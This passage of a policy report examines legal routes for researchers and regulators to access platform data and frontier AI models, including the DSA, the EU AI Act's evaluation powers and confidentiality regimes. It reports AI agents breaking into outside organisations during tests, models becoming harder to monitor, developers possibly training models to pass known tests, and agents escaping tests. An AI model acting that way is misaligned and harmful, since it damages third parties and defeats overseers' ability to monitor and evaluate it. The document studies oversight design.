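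In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaking this rule. X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that the access X offered was equivalent to a commercial product that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

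The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released a redacted copy of the decision. The Commission held that X was too strict in rejecting researchers who couldn't prove beyond doubt that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. It also classed a wait of more than two months as undue delay, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Digital Services Act*. Eligible researchers can scrape public data (collect it automatically) without asking the platform first. Companies can't use prices to restrict research or reject researchers because of their affiliation or location, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

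Researchers can also enforce this right themselves. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data until 30 June so it could study risks around the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues say the ruling confirms that researchers have an individual right to public data and can sue in the country where they are based. The non-profit had lost an earlier case about the German elections because it waited too long to go to court. Courts can therefore help with urgent research if the researchers have lawyers ready.

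The Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems on 15 July 2026, after rejecting its first attempt. X agreed to:

- state in its terms of service that eligible researchers may scrape public data
- process applications faster and stop excluding eligible researchers "in error"
- provide free access to generous volumes of data through its programming interface.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, calls this a victory for researchers but complains that few details are public. Researchers will have to apply for access to find out whether X has changed. The right to public data took effect in 2023, so getting this far with a company that resisted took about three years.

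X itself decides on requests for public data, and its low acceptance rate suggests that a company shouldn't choose who studies it. Article 40(4) avoids this conflict of interest by giving the decision to a regulator, but the regulators had approved nobody by mid-September. Comparing the two acceptance rates is somewhat unfair, because internal data are more sensitive and the Article 40(4) procedure is much newer. Still, it suggests that a statute needs to do more than take the decision away from the company.

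### ChatGPT joins the list

The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI must comply with the rules on researcher access from January 2027. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Irish coordinator will help the Commission supervise ChatGPT. The coordinator would also handle researchers' applications for OpenAI's internal data.

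This will be an important test of whether the application model works for a frontier developer. A researcher might ask how often ChatGPT gives harmful advice to teenagers in distress, or request the results of tests OpenAI ran before launching a feature. Requests for public data will probably yield much less, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. About 159 million people in the EU use its search function, but many conversations never involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if they are right, the law is about risks from a service that people in the EU use. A study of whether ChatGPT helps people plan attacks might qualify, since public security is one of the listed risks. It would be much harder to justify a request for data on a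 model that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The Commission and the Irish coordinator will have more power than the researchers. Under Article 40, they can order OpenAI to hand over data and to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. But they may use this data only to monitor compliance with the Act. They can't pass it on to academics for research, so researchers will have to request it separately and wait for approval.

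### Health data

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will apply a similar model to medicine. Hospitals, drug companies, medical device makers and other holders of health data will have to make it available for approved purposes. Applicants will need a permit from a health data access body, a public authority that each country must set up. The body generally has three months to decide on a complete application, and the data holder then has three months to supply the data, though both periods can be extended.

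The regulation differs from the DSA in several ways. The company gives the data to the access body, which lets the applicant analyse them in a secure environment. Companies, as well as universities, can apply for permits. Article 53 also allows health research that involves "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems. An evaluator could use the records of thousands of patients to check whether a diagnostic model misses more cancers in women than in men.

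Such a permit would help an evaluator test a model, but wouldn't necessarily give the evaluator access to the model or to the developer's own tests. The duty to supply data applies to holders of health data, and most of a frontier developer's records have nothing to do with health. An evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation if the model were not publicly available.

Companies can't refuse to supply health data just because it contains trade secrets. Under Article 52, they must tell the access body which parts are secret and why. The body then decides how to protect them, for example by requiring the applicant to sign a contract. If the body can't satisfactorily address a serious risk of infringing the company's rights, it must refuse access. A drug company therefore has a reason to argue that no safeguard is good enough. That argument is harder to make under the DSA because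 a platform must propose an alternative.

Most of these duties to supply data will start in March 2029, and those for some categories, including clinical trials and genetic data, will start in March 2031. Applicants will have to pay. Marie Zins, of the French data protection authority, warned at an event in November 2026 that the best-funded research teams could get most of the benefit, Alliancy reported. Small non-profits that evaluate AI could face the same disadvantage.

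### The British power

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows a minister, but does not oblige them, to make regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. Companies have no duty to share information under the Act until a minister makes such regulations. The regulations could establish a system like the EU's, with a body that approves researchers and penalties for companies that refuse to share information.

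There is little sign that ministers have used the power. In September 2026, more than a year after the Act passed, Boutopoulou (2026) was still calling for better access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Boutopoulou, who is on the policy research team of a taskforce funded by the public programme Smart Data Research UK, argues that governments are imposing new protections for children online but independent researchers struggle to get the data to check whether they work. Researchers also find it harder to rely on companies to share data voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for studying Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

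A legislature might prefer a power like this because officials can work out the details later. The EU also left details for later, and its researchers waited 20 months for them even though the duty to share data was already law. British researchers have no such duty to rely on, and their wait could last as long as ministers have other priorities.

### Asking for data you can't see

An approval is useful only if the researcher asked for the right data. Under the DSA, an application must describe the data, including their format and scope, and explain why the research needs them. Both are difficult for someone who has never seen the company's systems. The psychologist might ask TikTok how long teenagers watched each video. If TikTok also keeps a score that predicts how each video will affect them, that score might be much more useful to her, but she might not know to ask for it.

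The Commission anticipated the problem and requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold. The catalogues should cover the risks each company has identified and its measures against them. They don't have to be complete, but researchers can ask for unlisted data. Weller described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Companies have little reason to improve them, since listing more data encourages more requests.

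The coordinators could help by checking a company's catalogue against its internal inventory. They can already demand data from companies to check compliance, and this power arguably covers such a check. The overviews they must publish would also show later applicants what earlier ones received, but no overviews will appear until a coordinator issues a request.

Companies and researchers may also disagree about what counts as data, which neither the DSA nor the Commission's regulation defines. According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms tend to interpret the word as anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. This would leave out much of what some researchers study, such as internal discussions in which staff decided how to handle a risk. A sharing law for frontier AI could avoid this dispute by listing the records it covers, including messages and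 drafts where they matter.

Even with a well-described request, the researcher receives only what the company extracts from its systems. An engineer could leave out some users by mistake, or the company could choose a month when its figures looked good. Zaccour and colleagues' simulations show how easily trimmed or anonymised records can mislead an auditor. The risk is smaller with Medicare claims, because the government already has them when an evaluator asks.

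Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledged in November that researchers will need to compare companies' data with other sources, such as advertising records, transparency reports and court documents. Researchers can also use the Commission's public database of more than 45 billion decisions by platforms to remove or restrict content, scrape public posts, or ask users to donate their own data. If TikTok's extract lists 10,000 views for a video but the public counter shows two million, something is wrong with the extract. Outsiders have far fewer ways to check a frontier developer's internal test results, especially for an unreleased model.

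## Regulators that appoint evaluators to work on their behalf

An evaluator who works for a regulator can sometimes inspect a company's systems directly, whereas a researcher who uses the Digital Services Act sees only the data that the platform extracts for her. If the law allows a regulator to examine source code and to appoint outsiders to do so, the company must give them access to it, even if it would never have hired them.

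In return, the evaluator gives up much of its independence. The regulator chooses the question, sets the deadline and receives the report. An evaluator that hopes for more work from the regulator also has a reason not to report facts that would embarrass it, such as that officials ignored an earlier warning.

### Documents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint evaluators to examine frontier developers' models on its behalf. The Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm.

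The Commission can start by requesting documents under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and the deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Outside evaluators don't normally see the answers. The main exception is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed for two-year terms, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported.

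Suppose three panel members are studying how a developer monitors its AI agents and need its internal incident logs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission appoints one of them as rapporteur, the member who leads the task, and the other two as contributors.
2. At least a third of the panel authorises the rapporteur to ask for the logs.
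3. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the logs and why a smaller request wouldn't be enough.
4. The AI Office assesses within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
5. If the Commission obtains the logs, the rapporteur promises to use them only for the task and describes how the three members will protect them. They can then read the logs through a secure system for a limited time.

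This power to share is fairly weak. If the AI Office finds the request necessary and proportionate, it "may" prepare a decision ordering the developer to answer, but it doesn't have to. It can also refuse access at the last step if it foresees a security risk. Panel members can't start the process unless the Commission has appointed one of them as rapporteur.

The deadline is a strength, since US chemicals law sets none for answering states' requests. However, the AI Office can suspend the deadline by asking for more information. The AI Office must also report regularly on requests and decisions to the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, so governments will find out if the Office keeps refusing the panel's requests.

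Under Article 90, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must support it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by requesting information or evaluating the model. If it decides not to, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to publish its reasons. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requested, so they aren't paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

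### Testing a model under Article 92

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, in two cases. The first is when the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying. The second is when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf, but it does not have to.

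The article mentions access through programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, is much more specific. Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission can order access to:

- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training
- its source code
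- the infrastructure that hosts it
- its internal state while someone is using it, including the ability to change that state.

The Commission can order the developer to give evaluators any level of access that its own employees have, as long as this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It can also set a time limit and minimum speeds. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the work. For example, if a test needs 10,000 queries a day, the developer couldn't cap the evaluator at 100. Goyal and colleagues recommend specifying access, data and compute together, and a well-written order could specify most of this.

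The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The developer could otherwise use the logs to learn which dangers the Commission was testing for, and train the model to behave well on those tests. But without logs, it would be harder to find out what happened if an evaluator's test went wrong and the model attacked an outside system.

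On paper, these powers are much broader than any OpenAI has granted its embedded assessors. A developer might argue that the regulation goes further than the Act allows, because Article 92 doesn't mention weights or hosting infrastructure. The Commission would presumably reply that both fall under "further appropriate technical means". The regulation covers access to the model, and Article 91 covers documents, but neither clearly entitles an expert to interview the developer's staff. METR's investigators relied heavily on conversations with staff at OpenAI. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access, which might partly fill this gap.

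### Who the experts are and whether they can publish

The Commission can advertise for experts, draw up a standing list from the applicants, and pick from that list without a new competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire an organisation under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. A standing list could save a lot of time, since a competition held after a dangerous model appears might not finish until the model is no longer in use.

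When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider its own earlier appointments of the expert, which is a sensible check against evaluators becoming dependent on the regulator.

The contract check could count against many of the best-qualified people. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, among the panel members. Both organisations made agreements with OpenAI in 2026. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but the regulation refers to contractual relationships, and an unpaid agreement is still a contract. The Commission could still appoint such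 people, because the check is only a factor to consider. If it applied the check strictly, it would have to rely on academics and on evaluators with little recent experience inside a frontier developer.

Experts must declare their interests, keep sensitive information confidential and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. The Commission assesses those protocols, or the expert's access to suitable ones, before appointing anyone. The developer can object that an expert lacks the necessary skill or independence, but it has no veto. The Commission can dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the point. (The dismissal clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, a slip that a developer's lawyers might enjoy.)

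No clause gives the experts a right to publish. They must follow the EU's general rule on professional secrecy and the confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the AI Act. Neither forbids publishing conclusions that contain nothing confidential, but the experts work on the Commission's behalf, so the Commission will probably decide what they publish and when. By contrast, the scientific panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

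Outsiders can't check experts' work if the experts can't publish it. Confidential peer review could help. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that evaluators had reviewed one another's assessments at a workshop the Commission was using to prepare the regulation, and that peer review might add to companies' worries about confidentiality. The final text of the regulation doesn't mention peer review.

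The Commission's position on publication may still develop. In January 2027, the AI Office will host a workshop on embedded evaluations. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks what publication rights would be reasonable, on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and how long a delay might last. The answers could easily apply to the Commission's own experts too.

### What the Commission has done since August

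The Commission seems to have only requested information so far, without running any tests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler represents companies that supply AI models. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Another covered model security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests.

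The AI Office was also looking into the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

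In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why this was necessary. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, asking companies more questions will have limited use, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. An evaluator with access to the hosting infrastructure might notice incidents the company missed.

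Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. Several civil society groups want the Commission to move faster, and in an open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask it to use every step available, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results. By early December, no Article 92 evaluation had become public.

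The AI Office has at least made some preparations. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and member of the panel, had become the office's lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says the office is also developing a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July.

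A legal dispute might limit what an evaluation can cover. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission couldn't order access to an internal model like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI could keep refusing to let outsiders query it.

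### The wait for Mythos

Before August 2026, the Commission couldn't order access to any model and had to negotiate. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. By May, the Commission still didn't have access despite repeated meetings, although the British AI Security Institute had already tested the model. The Decoder reported that a Commission spokesperson avoided saying whether the Commission had formally asked for access.

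In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported that Anthropic also told the Commission it needed the US government's permission, and that the White House restricted foreign access to the model for a time. ENISA got a later version, Mythos 5, in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It didn't get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

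The Commission already had its new powers by then, but it credited the result to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. An order under Article 92 could have settled the argument about scope much sooner. It would have been less useful against the White House, because a developer can't easily obey a European order if its own government forbids it. The Commission could respond by fining the developer or keeping the model off the European market, but neither would let its experts test the model.

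### NASA and Toyota's throttle software

Regulators in other fields have used outside experts for much longer. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many people suspected that the electronic throttle was also to blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had little software expertise, so in March 2010 it brought in NASA.

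NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's source code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether interference could open the throttle. In February 2011, they reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous acceleration drivers described, but that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, announcing, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NHTSA published NASA's report with some confidential passages blacked out, so readers could compare his claim with what the engineers wrote.

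Testimony in a 2013 Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal Camry crash later cast doubt on the review. The software expert Michael Barr, who had studied the source code for much longer than NASA, told the jury that he had found defects that could make the car accelerate by itself. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory had a certain protection against errors. The jury awarded $3 million in damages, and Toyota settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

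Toyota denied that its software was at fault, and the jury's verdict doesn't settle the engineering question. But if Barr was right about the memory, even evaluators with the source code and government backing can be misled by a false description of the system. An AI evaluator could be misled in the same way if a developer misdescribed how it had trained a model. An Article 92 order should therefore give experts enough access to check the descriptions they receive.

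### California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine the state's electronic voting systems. One group of researchers read the source code, while another tried to break into the machines. The companies had good reason to cooperate because Bowen could withdraw approval for their products. She withdrew approval for a system that ES&S submitted too late for the review.

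The researchers worked for about two months on systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, and found serious security flaws in all three. Bowen published their reports within weeks. The published reports described the flaws, but the researchers put details that would have helped an attacker into confidential annexes. On 3 August, Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems and approved them again under strict new conditions. These limited most polling places with Diebold or Sequoia touchscreens to one machine, mainly for voters with disabilities.

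The manufacturers and some county officials complained that the tests were unrealistic, because real attackers wouldn't have the source code or unlimited time alone with the machines. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as a forecast of stolen elections. But attackers can steal source code, and an evaluator with two months needs some advantages to match a criminal with several years. Frontier developers could make the same complaint about an evaluator who has the model weights, and a similar answer would apply.

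The annexes are the feature most worth copying. They show that a regulator can quickly release a critical report on secret software if the evaluators write the public and confidential parts separately from the start.

### Skilled persons in British finance

The UK's financial regulators routinely use outside reviewers. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", typically an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. Usually the firm proposes a reviewer and the regulator approves or rejects the choice. Since 2013, the regulators have also been able to appoint reviewers themselves.

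The firm pays in either case. A review can cost from tens of thousands of pounds to several million. Because the regulator doesn't pay, it can order many of them. The FCA's predecessor commissioned 88 reviews in 2009/10, 140 in 2010/11 as it tightened supervision after the financial crisis, and 111 in 2011/12. The FCA has since typically ordered several dozen a year.

A consulting firm may go easy on a bank that chose it and might hire it again. The regulator's right to reject a reviewer reduces this risk, and appointing the reviewer directly reduces it further. AI regulators may find this arrangement attractive because testing a frontier model is expensive. If they adopt it, they should probably choose the evaluator themselves and make the developer pay.

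Skilled persons report to the regulator, and the public rarely sees their reports. The best-known exception is a review the FCA commissioned in 2014 of how Royal Bank of Scotland's restructuring unit had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewers reported to the FCA in September 2016 that mistreatment was widespread. British law generally makes it a crime to disclose confidential information from such a review without the consent of those it concerns, and the FCA published only a summary, in late 2017. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons then demanded the full report and published it in February 2018.

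### Who picks, pays, instructs and publishes

| | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 92 | Commission; the developer can object | Commission, presumably | Commission | Experts have no right to publish; probably the Commission decides |
| NASA and Toyota | NHTSA | US government | NHTSA | NHTSA, with redactions |
| California's voting machines | Secretary of State | The state, under its contract with the university | Secretary of State | Secretary of State, with confidential annexes |
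| UK, section 166 | Usually the firm, with the regulator's approval | The firm | Regulator | Usually nobody |

The regulator sets the questions in every case, so the evaluator's freedom depends mostly on who gets to see the answers. California and NHTSA had public controversies to resolve, so they had to publish something. British regulators mostly use section 166 to supervise firms, and secrecy suits both the regulator and the firm. The Commission could end up in either position. It would face pressure to publish after a widely reported break-in, but if it quietly tested an unreleased model, it might find it easier to share the results only with the developer.

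The Commission could follow California's example without changing the law. When it next advertises for experts, it could promise that each evaluation will produce a public report by a fixed date, with the dangerous and commercially sensitive details in an annex. Experts would then know before they applied that their findings would be published, and the developer would have little time to haggle over them.

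## Deciding confidentiality claims and protecting what stays secret

The researchers who tested California's voting machines wrote the public and confidential parts of their reports themselves. But when a company files a document with a regulator, the company usually first marks the passages it considers confidential. It has little reason to mark too few, so someone else needs to check its claims.

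Suppose a frontier developer files a risk assessment and marks nearly all of it confidential. A regulator could divide it like this:

| Passage | Who can read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion that the model is safe to release, with the main test scores | Everyone | Competitors learn little from it, and the public can hold the developer to it |
| The test questions, and a known way round the model's safeguards | Regulator and evaluators | Publication would spoil the tests or help attackers, but evaluators need both to check the conclusion |
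| The recipe for mixing the training data, and the price of computing power | Regulator | Rivals would value both, and this evaluation doesn't need them |

The split between what evaluators see and what stays secret depends on the evaluation. An evaluator checking whether the model had learned about weapons from its training data would need at least part of the training recipe. The public version should also describe what was redacted, since "two paragraphs on how users bypassed the safeguards" gives readers much more information than a black rectangle.

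### Proving that a chemical secret is a secret

TSCA, the US chemicals law that lets states and doctors see some confidential data, also has unusually detailed rules on what companies can keep confidential. Under section 14, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company must claim confidentiality when it files the information. It must state that:

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret
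- no other federal law requires disclosure
- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm
- it has a reasonable basis to believe that others couldn't readily discover the information by reverse engineering.

The third statement is a harm test like the one the Supreme Court later removed from the public-records exemption. The company must usually also substantiate its claim with specific facts. EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* warns that it isn't enough to assert, without explanation, that disclosure would cost the company money. Some types of information need no substantiation, including manufacturing processes, customers' names, sales information and the exact composition of mixtures.

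EPA has 90 days to review a claim. It must check all claims that a chemical's identity is secret, except for chemicals not yet on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. It chooses the quarter by taking every fourth submission, which prevents officials from skipping the difficult ones.

If EPA rejects a claim, it must explain why in writing and generally wait 30 days before disclosing the information. If the company sues in that time, EPA must usually wait for the court to rule. If EPA misses its 90-day deadline, the claim stands. An overworked agency therefore protects secrets by default, whereas Medicare's 60-day rule for evaluators' measures favours the evaluator.

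Most claims that need substantiation expire after ten years. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and the company must request an extension, with fresh evidence, at least 30 days before. There is no limit on the number of extensions. If the company doesn't ask, EPA can disclose the information without another warning. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) gives 22 June 2026 as the first expiry date, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that claims had begun to expire by mid-year.

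Ten years would be far too long to keep most information about an AI model confidential. An AI law could make confidentiality claims for a model's test results expire when the developer withdraws the model. Training methods might deserve longer protection, because developers can reuse them in the next model.

Section 14 also denies protection to most health and safety studies. If a chemical is on the market, a company generally can't claim confidentiality for a study of whether the chemical causes cancer, or for the data behind the study. EPA also can't cite commercial confidentiality to refuse a public-records request for the study. The exception is information that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. A similar rule for AI could make safety test results public and keep the training method secret. It would also need an exception, rarely required for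 chemicals, for detailed accounts of how a model helped testers plan an attack, because those could help a real attacker.

A company that claims a chemical's identity is confidential must supply a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable. If EPA approves the claim, it gives the chemical a unique identifier and puts it on every non-confidential document about that chemical. Readers can then see that several studies concern the same substance without learning which one. A regulator could also assign identifiers to an AI developer's internal models, so that an evaluator who reads about an incident in one filing can find the tests of the same model in another.

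### How many claims fail

When companies have to prove that information is confidential, they often fail, at least in part. EPA had made 10,693 final decisions under the 2016 rules by 1 April 2025, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved all the claims under review in 61% of cases, denied all of them in 28% and split its decision in 11%.

The rejection rate has varied a lot. By June 2019, EPA had approved 523 cases in full, approved 34 in part and finally denied five, with ten more denials still open to appeal, according to figures reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. A year later, EPA counted 602 denials among 1,581 final decisions. The jump probably reflects a change in how EPA reviewed claims or in which cases it finished first, since companies are unlikely to have become so much worse at identifying their own secrets in a year.

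Outsiders had trouble telling whether the early approvals were justified. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, calculated that EPA had approved 97.8% of one early set of claims in whole or in part. For 608 of the claims it approved in full, EPA gave the same one-sentence reason, essentially that the claim met the legal requirements. A regulator can give a more specific reason without revealing the secret, for example that a competitor could use the information to copy a manufacturing step.

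These figures are also an imperfect measure of how often companies exaggerate. A company can lose because it didn't send enough evidence, even if the information is valuable. And EPA doesn't review claims for the types of information that need no substantiation, or most claims about anything but chemical identity.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2005, GAO reported that about 95% of companies' notices of new chemicals contained some information the companies claimed was confidential. EPA was challenging only about 14 claims a year, mostly over health and safety studies, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. EPA picked claims that looked weak, so most other claims were probably stronger. Still, the companies that withdrew claims when asked to justify them probably had no good reasons for making them.

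In 1994, EPA proposed that companies substantiate many claims when they made them and that claims expire, but industry strongly opposed the plan and EPA never finalised it, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*. In 2010, EPA announced that it would reject most claims for chemical identities in health and safety studies, and began reviewing more than 16,000 identities that companies had claimed as secret. Congress didn't add up-front substantiation and expiry to the Act until 2016.

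Reviewing claims one at a time is also slow. EPA had about 7,500 cases under review in April 2025, calculated by subtracting finished cases from the total. That is close to the 7,121 it had reported the previous October. EPA's April table lists 17,364 cases under review, but that can't be right because it doesn't match the table's other figures. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee far fewer companies, but one risk assessment can contain hundreds of redactions.

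### Deciding in advance by type of data

EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program avoids most of this work by deciding what is confidential before companies file. Large emitters and suppliers of fuels and industrial gases report to the program every year. In 2011, EPA sorted the data they submit into categories and set the confidentiality status of most of them by regulation. A factory's emissions are public because the Clean Air Act bars companies from keeping emissions data secret, while many production figures are confidential. Companies don't need to submit confidentiality claims for EPA to review in either case.

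The difficult category was the inputs to the emissions calculations, such as how much raw material a plant used. Companies argued that these figures could reveal their costs to rivals. EPA postponed collecting many of them and eventually provided software for the most sensitive ones. The company enters its figures, the software calculates the emissions and checks for errors, and EPA receives the results without keeping the figures. The company must keep records in case EPA wants to inspect them.

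The programme may not survive. In September 2025, EPA proposed ending the reporting duty for most types of facility, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. EPA received more than 50,000 comments and hadn't made a final decision by November 2026. That October, it postponed the deadline for 2025 emissions reports for a second time, to 10 March 2027, and two environmental groups sued. The existing duties still apply to more than 8,000 facilities. The dispute is about whether companies should report emissions at all, so it provides little evidence on whether advance decisions on confidentiality work.

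Advance decisions would suit the routine parts of a frontier developer's filings. A regulation could make the date and severity of every incident public, give evaluators the full incident report, and let only the regulator see supplier contracts. Developers would know the rules before they filed, which matters under Monsanto. But frontier AI changes quickly. A category called "test results" might contain harmless scores one year and instructions for a cyberattack the next, so the regulator would need a way to make exceptions.

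### One week to object

The European Commission's implementing regulation on AI Act proceedings handles confidentiality claims much faster than TSCA. Under Article 9, the Commission can require a company to identify the confidential parts of a document and set a deadline for it to:

- justify each claim
- supply a version with the confidential parts clearly redacted
- briefly describe each redaction in terms that aren't confidential.

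If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim the company has given reasons for, either because the information isn't secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The company then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company. The company can use that time to ask an EU court to intervene.

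Article 9 applies only after the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. The information goes mainly to the accused developer, which has a right to see the evidence against it, and the article gives evaluators no rights. It doesn't cover the Commission's ordinary requests for information, so it didn't apply to the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 unless the Commission opened such proceedings.

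| | TSCA section 14 | Greenhouse gas programme | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator decides | Within 90 days of a claim, if it reviews the claim | Before companies file, for most data | During proceedings that could lead to a fine |
| If the company gives no reasons | Claim fails, unless the information is exempt from substantiation | No reasons needed for categories already decided | Commission may treat the information as not confidential |
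| If the regulator does nothing | Information stays secret, usually for up to ten years | The advance decision applies | Information stays secret |
| Wait after the regulator rejects a claim | 30 days, or until a court rules | None for categories already decided | One week, or longer if the company objects |

An AI law could decide in advance which common types of record are confidential and use a process like Article 9's for the rest. One week is probably too short for a developer to review a long technical document, but the law could require the developer to submit a redacted version and its reasons for claiming confidentiality with the original filing, leaving the week for disputed passages. Evaluators shouldn't have to wait while the regulator decides whether a passage can be public, because they could read it in confidence either way.

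### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies have let researchers study confidential records for decades. Many of them decide how to do so with the Five Safes, a set of questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. Suppose an evaluator wants to read incident reports from three frontier developers to find out whether their agents escape from tests in similar ways. The regulator would ask:

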